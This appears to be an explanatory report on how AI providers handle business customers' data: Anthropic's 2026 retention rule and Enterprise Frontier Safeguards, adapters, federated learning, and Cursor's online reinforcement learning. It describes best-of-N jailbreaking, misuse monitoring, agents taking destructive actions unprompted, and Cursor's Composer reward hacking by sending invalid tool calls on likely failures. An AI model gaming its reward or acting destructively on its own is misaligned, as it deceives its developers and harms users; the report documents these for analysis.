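The provider enforces tenant isolation by checking which account each request comes from and giving the request access only to that customer's files and conversations. This protection failed in March 2023, when a ChatGPT bug exposed users' conversations to other users.

Frozen weights are a further safeguard because they can't carry anything from one firm's session into a competitor's. A shared model that kept learning from its work would lose this safeguard.

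A provider can still access data that it isolates from other customers. Muse users have separate machines, but Meta still collects lessons from them. OpenAI encrypts business data in storage and in transit and lets customers control their own keys, but a model normally has to process the text in readable form. With an ordinary business account, the contract is the main thing that stops the provider from copying stored conversations into a training run.

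Anthropic's commercial terms treat customer content as confidential, and a customer could ask a court to order the company to stop misusing it. But the terms exclude lost profits and generally limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on Claude could recover about $50,000 at most, even if a leaked method were worth millions. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. The terms allow signed amendments, so a customer with enough bargaining power could ask for stronger protection.

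Some arrangements require less trust in the provider. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a system for automated safety checks, keeps encrypted records in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Meta has promised Muse users encryption that would prevent even Meta from reading their data, and anyone who used it would presumably also stop contributing to the shared lessons.

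Companies can also get Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where Amazon or Google hosts the model. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic has no technical access to the customer's part of the system, so it could not simply take the data for training. There is an exception for what Anthropic calls Covered Models, whose inputs and outputs it may keep for safety reviews even if it has promised the customer zero data retention. Some of its largest customers disputed this exception in 2026.

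## Anthropic's data retention rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to approved partners. These were the first Covered Models. Under a new condition, Anthropic would keep everything customers sent to the models and everything the models returned for at least 30 days. The condition overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted, and it also applied on other companies' platforms.

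Most customers would have noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and from the chat product in its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule affected only organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, whether they used Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic approved these agreements individually and could already store content under them when it needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, but the June rule made storage routine for the new models.

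Customers who objected could keep ZDR by staying on older Claude models, or they could divide their work. On Anthropic's own platform, an administrator could turn on retention for one workspace (a part of the account with its own settings) and leave the others unchanged. For example, a firm with an accounting agent could have used Fable 5 to research public tax rules and an older model to read its clients' ledgers.

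### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Anthropic adopted the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many steps that look harmless separately. A system that discards each request after checking it cannot compare it with later ones.

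OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example of the same problem in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a security engineer, but together they may suggest an attack.

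Anthropic gave two further reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its September announcement of a replacement system. Thieves had stolen business customers' login credentials, and it is hard to spot a thief without knowing what the customer's normal traffic looks like. Agents had also taken destructive actions on their own.

Under the June rule, automated systems scanned the stored conversations. Anthropic's employees could not read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, the systems flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*,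 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The rule did not permit Anthropic to train on the records. The company said it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

### The reaction from June to September

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch, while its lawyers assessed the rule. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the limit as temporary. Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to its cloud customers through its Foundry platform.

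The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic store the private questions. Such a test loses its value if the questions leak.

Neither model was available from 12 June to 1 July. In July the dispute widened from data storage to include businesses' know-how. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned businesses against relying on models from the leading AI companies. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Nadella's argument that "you essentially pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the proprietary knowledge that makes the model useful. Some executives also feared that an AI company would use what it learned to build a competing product.

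Nadella and Karp both had a commercial interest in the issue. Microsoft has its own AI models, and Palantir sells software that helps organizations use AI with their own data. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had also begun training on individual Copilot users' code three months earlier. The two men's warnings may still be right, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary customers thought.

In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* summarized a report by The Information that some companies were limiting which models their employees could use and for which tasks. It traced the companies' concerns to the June rule, although they were also worried about training on their intellectual property and about metadata. By then Anthropic had announced its replacement for the rule, so changing where it stored conversations had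 not resolved all of their concerns.

Storing customer data can cause practical problems even if the company promises not to train on it. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. A bank that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and update its contracts with them. Other rules restrict who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to see it.

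### How the two replacement systems work

OpenAI used the dispute to compete for Anthropic's customers. On 19 August it published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which reaffirmed zero data retention for eligible API customers and previewed Private Safety Processing. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and a new model, Fable 5.1.

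OpenAI's post probably added to the pressure on Anthropic but is unlikely to have started the change. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, which would have been hard to do in 13 days. In a risk report published the week before OpenAI's post, Anthropic had already predicted that the June rule, which it called essential, would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

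With EFS, a record of each request and answer goes into storage the customer controls, such as its own Amazon or Google cloud account, and the customer can encrypt it with its own keys. Once the record is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. Automated monitoring then looks for patterns across a rolling window of these records.

If the monitoring finds a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and all the data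 stays in that company's cloud.

OpenAI's system is similar, but one planned option would store the data on OpenAI's own servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI can use the alerts to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer can appeal. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report them.

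| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Which people can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ZDR agreements with Anthropic | Not stored, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Normally nobody at Anthropic |
| June rule | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers of Bedrock or Google's platform | Approved reviewers, mainly after an automated flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In cloud storage the customer controls | The customer's own staff |
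| Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's key | The customer's own staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares them |

In both new systems, the provider's software still has to read conversations to check them. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", and that in August neither company had published an independent audit. Customers have to trust that the software sends out only what the provider says it does.

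Some technical methods can reduce the need for that trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is processing it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a machine is running. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A customer who has checked one version of the monitoring software still knows little about the next version.

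### What had changed by November

Anthropic's first concession took effect on 1 September, 12 weeks after the rule. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, more than five months after the rule began. Eligible customers could use it on Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through Amazon Web Services, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

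The rule remained in force. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period and applies it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. The temporary ZDR option covers the Fable models but not Mythos, and only for a customer's internal business applications. A company that builds products on Claude needs separate terms before it can offer ZDR to its own customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the option.

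Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they now control where it is stored, according to The Stack. Anthropic can therefore continue the monitoring it wanted the data for without having custody of some customers' data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is right that customers won a large concession, but The Stack's description is more exact, and some headlines overstated the reversal. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, though customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

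### How many customers refused

Public accounts of the refusals are vague about numbers. The DeepLearning.AI article says many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but does not estimate how many. An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini that the industry "totally rejected" the rule. The adviser spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, and he may have heard mostly from angry clients.

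Businesses kept using the model while the rule was in force. Anthropic measured four weeks of Fable usage in August across Claude Enterprise, Claude Code and the API to work out how much its September price cut would save. It did not publish the volume, and many of those users probably never had ZDR to give up.

Revenue doesn't settle the matter either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to go public, notes that revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. The rule was in effect for two months of that quarter, but the revenue total covers every model and every kind of customer. OpenAI clearly saw a chance to win business from Anthropic, but there are no figures for customers who switched.

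The best evidence for the premise that customers with especially valuable work are the least willing to hand over their data is who objected to the rule. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy, and it acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult. One firm it quotes says the new safeguards let it use AI in regulated and highly sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose these endorsements to promote EFS, but they fit the premise. The customers who objected also had enough bargaining power to get the rule changed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

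### Storage, training and access to the best model

A firm that won't let Anthropic store its ledgers for 30 days to catch hackers is very unlikely to let it store them for training. The contracts and confidentiality rules that made storage difficult would still apply, and training would add the risk that competitors benefit. So the firms that rejected the June rule probably wouldn't join any pool of shared experience, at least one that requires the provider to collect session records. The firms that accepted the rule might not join either, because they agreed only to monitoring.

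The episode also gives an early indication of what happens when a provider makes access to its best model conditional on data. Anthropic imposed this condition for safety monitoring, whereas Patel expects AI companies to impose it for training. Its largest customers got an exemption within 12 weeks, but they had leverage because OpenAI was offering advanced models without the condition. If every leading company had imposed it, they might have had to accept it. Anthropic's proviso about competitors suggests that the company understood this.

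Anthropic also offered little in exchange for the data beyond access to the model and better detection of misuse. Some firms that rejected the June rule might let a provider train on their less sensitive work for a discount or a better agent, particularly if they could divide their work between workspaces, as Anthropic's customers already could.

The rule delayed a better model for some firms. A company that insisted on ZDR went without Fable 5 for 12 weeks, including the period when nobody could use it, and would have missed any fleet-wide jump that arrived with that model. The new condition caused this delay, which did not recur for customers who qualified for the exemption. They could use Fable 5.1 with ZDR from the day of its release, and the exemption now also covers Fable 5.2. If either of these later models had contained a much better learning algorithm, these customers could have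 used it without sharing their data.

EFS also shows how a provider's software could work on a customer's records without the provider taking them. Anthropic does not use these records to train models or classifiers (the automated systems that flag misuse). But similar software could in principle train an adapter on a firm's records and keep both in the firm's own cloud account.

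## Learning kept separate for each customer

A provider could let its accounting agent learn at 1,000 firms without combining their books. It could give each firm a private memory file or a private set of weights, either of which would keep the lessons inside that firm. It could also use federated learning, in which the books stay where they are and the provider combines only the weight changes from training. Federated learning is still a form of pooling, because it passes lessons from one customer to another.

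### Memory files

The notes that agents already keep between sessions can stay in each firm's own storage. Every firm still uses the same weights, so the only addition is the extra text the model has to read. The notes also remain usable after an upgrade, because a new model can read what the old one wrote.

Looking things up has limits, though. The software company C3 AI has a programming framework that doesn't appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that models that could only retrieve the relevant information passed 11 per cent of C3's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60 per cent, but each response took roughly two minutes. C3 now trains its own model for this work.

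Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026), in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, give the example of the visual texture that distinguishes a tumor from a harmless artifact in a scan. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, and still expect context to remain the first way models adapt. Notes probably work better for bookkeeping than for radiology, since firms already write down many of their procedures.

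### Adapters

A language model's layers work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter, freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter has 262,144, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. A reduces the 8,192 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192. The adapter can therefore change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

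A model with 500 such matrices would take up about 67 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and an adapter for all of them would take up about 262 megabytes. A provider could therefore store adapters for 1,000 firms in about 262 gigabytes, compared with about 67 terabytes for 1,000 full copies of the model.

An adapter this small can still learn a good deal. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used Llama and Qwen models to compare adapters with full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights. It found that adapters learned just as well from small and medium-sized datasets, provided they were applied to all the layers and the training was set up properly. They fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter to absorb.

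In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information a reward contains. It trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so if a right-or-wrong score gives one bit per attempt, the model had 320,000 bits to learn from. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million numbers. An accounting firm that gave its agent 1,000 thumbs up or down every day would need more than eight years to produce 3 million bits. Self-distillation would provide information faster, because it corrects the model at every token.

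*Structure Over Scale* reports that in reinforcement learning with moderate batch sizes, raising an adapter's rank, and so its size, past a certain threshold made the model fail suddenly and irreversibly. A provider that trained 1,000 adapters automatically would need to catch such failures before customers encountered them.

### Serving many adapters from one machine

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps each firm's adapter separate from the shared model, so the provider can serve many customers together efficiently. Merging each adapter into a separate copy of the model would lose that efficiency. The server multiplies a whole batch of requests by the shared matrix W, then calculates each firm's small adapter term and adds it to that firm's result. It stores all the adapters in main memory and moves only the ones in use onto the AI chip.

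On one Nvidia A100 chip, their system handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5 per cent. Separate merged copies of the model handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory at 100. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the adapter calculations need special code because the server can't combine different users' adapters into one large multiplication.

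That test used a 7-billion-weight model and rank-8 adapters, both small by current commercial standards. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes the method also working outside the laboratory, on a website that served 25 specialized versions of another 7-billion-weight model to thousands of users from a single A100 GPU.

Serving a model is much less economical if each firm needs a full set of private weights. Patel estimates that a large model needs to produce 2,400 streams of text at once to run efficiently, and a firm whose agents produced 240 would have a tenth of that. A large bank might generate enough traffic to justify private weights, but most accounting firms wouldn't. Patel limits this argument to cases where a company's knowledge won't fit in an adapter, so the evidence that adapters learn well from modest datasets matters especially for small customers.

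### A company that trained its own model

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, first tried commercial models and simple adapters. According to Lorica, the models improved at the target tasks but got worse at other tasks. The company then retrained all the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-397B.

The work had two main stages. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first changed the model's values, including its political neutrality, to produce a version called Snowdon. Thomson Reuters then trained Snowdon on legal, tax, news and general material to make Thomson. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, reports scores for all three models, which show where the gains and losses arose.

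| Test area (score, %) | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Legal | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

The legal and tax gains came in the second stage, as expected from training on the company's own material. But almost all of the large improvement on long documents was already present in Snowdon, so the legal archive can't explain it. Most of the loss in coding also came with Snowdon, and later training recovered part of Snowdon's losses in factuality and robustness.

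Chen and colleagues call coding the only area with mild forgetting, though in their own results Thomson also scored below Qwen on factuality and robustness. These losses are modest given that training could change all of the model's weights. The team limited them by mixing in general material, restricting how much training could change the model, and repeatedly running a small set of general tests.

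Instruction-following needed particular care because specialized training tends to erode it first, according to work cited by the head of the research team in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026). A model trained this way might know more law but ignore a client's required format. Thomson ended up better at following instructions than Qwen.

The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole effort, including staff and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million. Thomson Reuters also had decades of edited material and thousands of legal and tax experts to judge the results. Few of the 1,000 accounting firms could do this themselves.

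Even Thomson Reuters, which has its own model, still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of the AI processing in CoCounsel, its assistant for professionals. Lorica reports that the company's model, Thomson, handles 5 to 10 per cent of that processing, mainly reviewing large sets of documents. A company with its own model would therefore still benefit if its suppliers released a better one.

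### Improving every customer's agent at once

A provider with a good enough learning algorithm could ship it to all 1,000 firms on the same day and train an adapter for each one overnight, so the whole fleet could still improve suddenly even if each firm's results are kept separate.

Simple versions of customer-specific learning already exist. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, had a customer whose coding agent needed to write links in an unusual format. Rewarding the right format, or training on correct examples, made the agent worse at coding in general. The company then had a second model review each completed job and write a hint about what the agent should have done. It used self-distillation to train the agent to behave as though it had seen the hint. Correct formatting rose from about 15 to 80 per cent (Denton, 2026, *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*).

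This was one narrow habit, and the account comes from the company selling the service. But the improvement came from one customer's own work, with nothing pooled from other customers. Denton says many businesses still only hand over a single batch of old records, while some are willing to start letting a model update as it works.

The computing required needn't prevent a wide release either. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. The total computing needed would still depend on how often each firm's agent trained and how much data it used.

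Providers also have a commercial reason to offer private learning. Patel points out that customers can now switch between AI models easily, but replacing an agent with months of experience would be like firing an employee who knows the company. The provider could charge more for such an agent even if it never used what the agent learned to serve other customers. This weakens the objection's premise that providers have no attractive alternative when customers refuse to share data.

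Upgrades are harder because an adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, so the provider would generally have to retrain it for a new model. C3 AI has repeated its training through five generations of open models. To retrain adapters for 1,000 accounting firms, someone would have to keep the firms' old records or a good set of examples drawn from them. A customer with zero data retention could keep these in its own cloud storage, much as some of Anthropic's customers now do with safety-monitoring records.

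### How Google's keyboard learns from its users

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as people type. Their messages are far better training material for this than web pages, but conventional training would require Google to collect private conversations. Federated learning instead trains the model on people's phones.

Google's server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own text and returns the changed weights, or the difference from the old ones. The server averages the results, giving more influence to phones with more examples, and then starts another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, write the rule as a weighted average:

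new w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K

Here w₁ is the set of weights from the first phone, n₁ is its number of training examples, and n is the total across all K phones. Suppose there are two phones, the first with 300 examples and the second with 100. If training leaves a weight at 0.8 on the first phone and 0.4 on the second, the new shared value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.7.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes an early Gboard model with 1.4 million weights, trained in five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for an older model based on counts of short word sequences. A similar model that Google had trained on a server was equally accurate.

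The messages stayed on the phones, but the weight changes could reveal what was in them. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used updates to a Gboard-style model to recover the words users had typed, and could often put them back into sentences. Adding some noise on each phone didn't stop the attack.

One of the two further protections Google now has is secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates. In a simplified version, two phones agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each altered update looks meaningless on its own, but the random number cancels out when the server adds the two updates together.

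Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the finished model could still memorize an unusual phrase. Differential privacy limits this risk by ensuring that any one person's data barely changes the probability of training a particular model. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) capped the size of each phone's update, then added random noise. They used at least 6,500 phones per round and noise with a standard deviation seven times the cap. That much noise hides a single phone's contribution, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of phones share.

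The table gives results from tests with live users. The privacy figure, zCDP, is a limit on how much one device can affect the model, so a lower number means stronger protection.

| Next-word model | Model it replaced | Change in accuracy | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Word-sequence counts | +12.49% | 0.48 |
| British English | Word-sequence counts | +7.72% | 0.48 |
| US English | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.11% | 1.31 |
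| US English, with secure aggregation | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.15% | 0.25 |

The US results show the effect of the privacy protections more clearly, because the German and British models also gained from switching to a neural network. Accuracy barely changed in the US, though users chose the suggestions slightly less often. Secure aggregation also made training noticeably slower.

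All of these models had stronger guarantees than the 2.6 that Xu and colleagues give for the US Census Bureau, but the guarantees are still looser than they may sound. For most of Gboard's models that re-rank possible words, epsilon, another standard measure, was about 9. In the worst case, this allows one device's data to change the odds of some outcome by a factor of about 8,000. The actual effect may be far smaller, but that isn't guaranteed.

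*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model trained on user data used both federated learning and differential privacy. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the several years of research and product work behind this change.

### From keyboards to large language models

Gboard's models are far smaller than those that run business agents. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) notes that phone systems combining federated learning with differential privacy can reliably train only models of about 10 million weights.

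Google gets around this by using the small models to help train large ones. A large model generates artificial messages, and small models trained on what real users type help estimate which are most realistic. Google gives those messages more weight when it trains the large model that proofreads text in Gboard. This improves the large model without giving it any text that users typed.

Companies have far more computing power than phones, so they can train larger models directly. Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated-learning platform, tested this in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026). The company divided public datasets unevenly among five simulated institutions and trained adapters for models of up to 9 billion weights. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its best model scored 65.9 per cent when trained on one institution's data, 71.4 per cent with federated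 learning, and 74.0 per cent when trained on all the data in one place.

Federated learning therefore delivered about two-thirds of the gain from pooling on that test. It did better in finance, where an 8-billion-weight model scored 69.1 per cent at judging the tone of financial text after training at a single institution, 86.3 per cent with federated learning, and 87.2 per cent with pooled data.

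These results suggest that isolation can hurt performance when each institution has only part of a small dataset. They are weaker evidence about an accounting agent that learns from months of work at one firm, because the simulated institutions were all learning the same task, with answers from a fixed list, whereas real firms differ in their procedures and often in what they consider a good result. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* also warns that federated learning alone gives no formal privacy guarantee, and the study didn't test any protection against leaks.

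Differential privacy would be difficult to add for business customers. Gboard's guarantee hides one device's contribution among millions, but an accounting firm would want to hide everything the whole firm contributed. Each firm would then count as one participant, and 1,000 firms would not be enough for even one of Gboard's 6,500-participant rounds. The provider could use smaller rounds, but only with weaker privacy or a less useful model.

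### Merging agents after they have grown apart

Federated learning brings all the copies back to the same weights after every round. Combining siloed agents is harder because they might work separately for six months before their provider asks to combine them.

In an early experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, giving each network a different set of 600 examples, and then averaged each pair's weights. The average performed better than either network when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different ones.

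The accounting agents would all start from the same model, which is encouraging, but they could still drift too far apart. A recent robot experiment suggests how much this varies between models. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained three robot-control models on data divided among eight participants, averaging the copies after each round, and compared their success rates with those of models trained on all the data together.

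π0.5 did as well with federated training as with pooled data, succeeding 97.5 per cent of the time compared with 97.0. With federated training, GR00T N1.7 fell from 96.75 to 91.0 per cent, mostly because it did worse on long tasks, and SmolVLA, the smallest model, fell from 90.0 to 75.25 per cent. The study attributes the difference to pretraining, since averaging the copies works only while they stay close to the model they started from.

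Large commercial models are heavily pretrained, so they may merge better than SmolVLA did. But the robots' copies were merged after every round, and none of these experiments tried to merge agents that had spent months in different jobs. Closing a quarter's books is also more like GR00T's long tasks than a single movement.

Adapters add a mathematical complication. Suppose two firms have adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. If the provider averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplies the results, it gets

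¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The two middle terms each combine half of one firm's adapter with half of the other's, a pairing neither firm trained. The provider can avoid this by averaging the complete products, but the average may need a higher rank. Two rank-16 adapters can require rank 32, and 1,000 can require the full 8,192. The provider would then have to change the shared weights or discard some of what the firms had learned.

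Even a perfect average might not be what customers want. If one firm books fuel under travel and another books it under vehicles, a setting halfway between them is useless to both. The averaging rule does not separate general lessons from local habits, so the provider would need to do that before merging.

### Whether a training ban covers federated updates

Anthropic's standard business terms ban training on customer content, and the ban is not limited to training on Anthropic's own servers. On a plain reading, it covers federated learning unless the customer agrees otherwise. The customer's records stay in its own systems, such as its cloud account, but the software that calculates a federated update still trains a model on them.

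The same wording could cover a private adapter, which is also trained on customer content. But a firm would have much less reason to refuse, because it alone would benefit. It could allow training for its own adapter and keep the ban on everything else.

Federated learning would be harder to sell to a firm that worries mainly about its competitors. Secure aggregation would stop the provider from seeing which firm contributed a method, and differential privacy would limit how much the model could reveal about any one participant. Even with both, the model could still learn a method that many firms use, and a newcomer could then get that method from the model.

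A provider might let a firm share only some of what its agent learns by giving the agent two adapters. The agent would use a shared adapter to learn, along with other firms' agents, how to deal with awkward tax portals, and a private one to learn the firm's prices and suppliers. It would work with both, but only changes to the shared adapter would go back to the provider. The firm would still have to trust the provider's software to send each lesson to the right adapter.

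## Cursor and the pull toward learning from all customers

At least one business product, the AI code editor Cursor, already learns from many customers at once. Its maker trains models on how programmers respond to the models and can release improved versions within hours. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and by the end of November the editor was called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Most of the public detail about this training dates from before the purchase.

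### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. In September 2025 the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a large record of which suggestions programmers accepted.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns that record into a training signal. In their simplified example, Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

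0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted earns a reward of 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. Training for the highest reward therefore teaches the model to show nothing when the chance is below 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method, policy gradient, lets the model vary its choices at random, then makes the well-rewarded choices more likely and the others less likely. The calculation needs reactions to the current version of the model, so each time Cursor changes the weights, it has to release the new version to get fresh reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, or about 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate.

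The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it is far short of learning to program better.

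### A new version every five hours

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, an agent model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The new version goes to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

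Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3 per cent less time for a response.

Five hours is fast enough for a fleet-wide jump, and far less than the months that Samsung and JPMorgan took to approve a chatbot. But the gains are small, and few programmers would notice a 2 per cent change in how often they kept an edit. When Cursor released a later model, Composer 2.5, it attributed the model's much larger improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

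User reactions are a noisy guide to quality, so each update needs a very large batch of them. Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed the reward. But because releases are so frequent, bad behavior that passes the tests can reach users quickly.

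An accounting agent would be harder to train this way because feedback would come more slowly. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but firms close their books only once a month, and an error might go unnoticed until the audit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer for coding agents too as they take on longer tasks, but they expect each response to be more informative because the user will be judging a finished job.

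### Whose code Cursor can use

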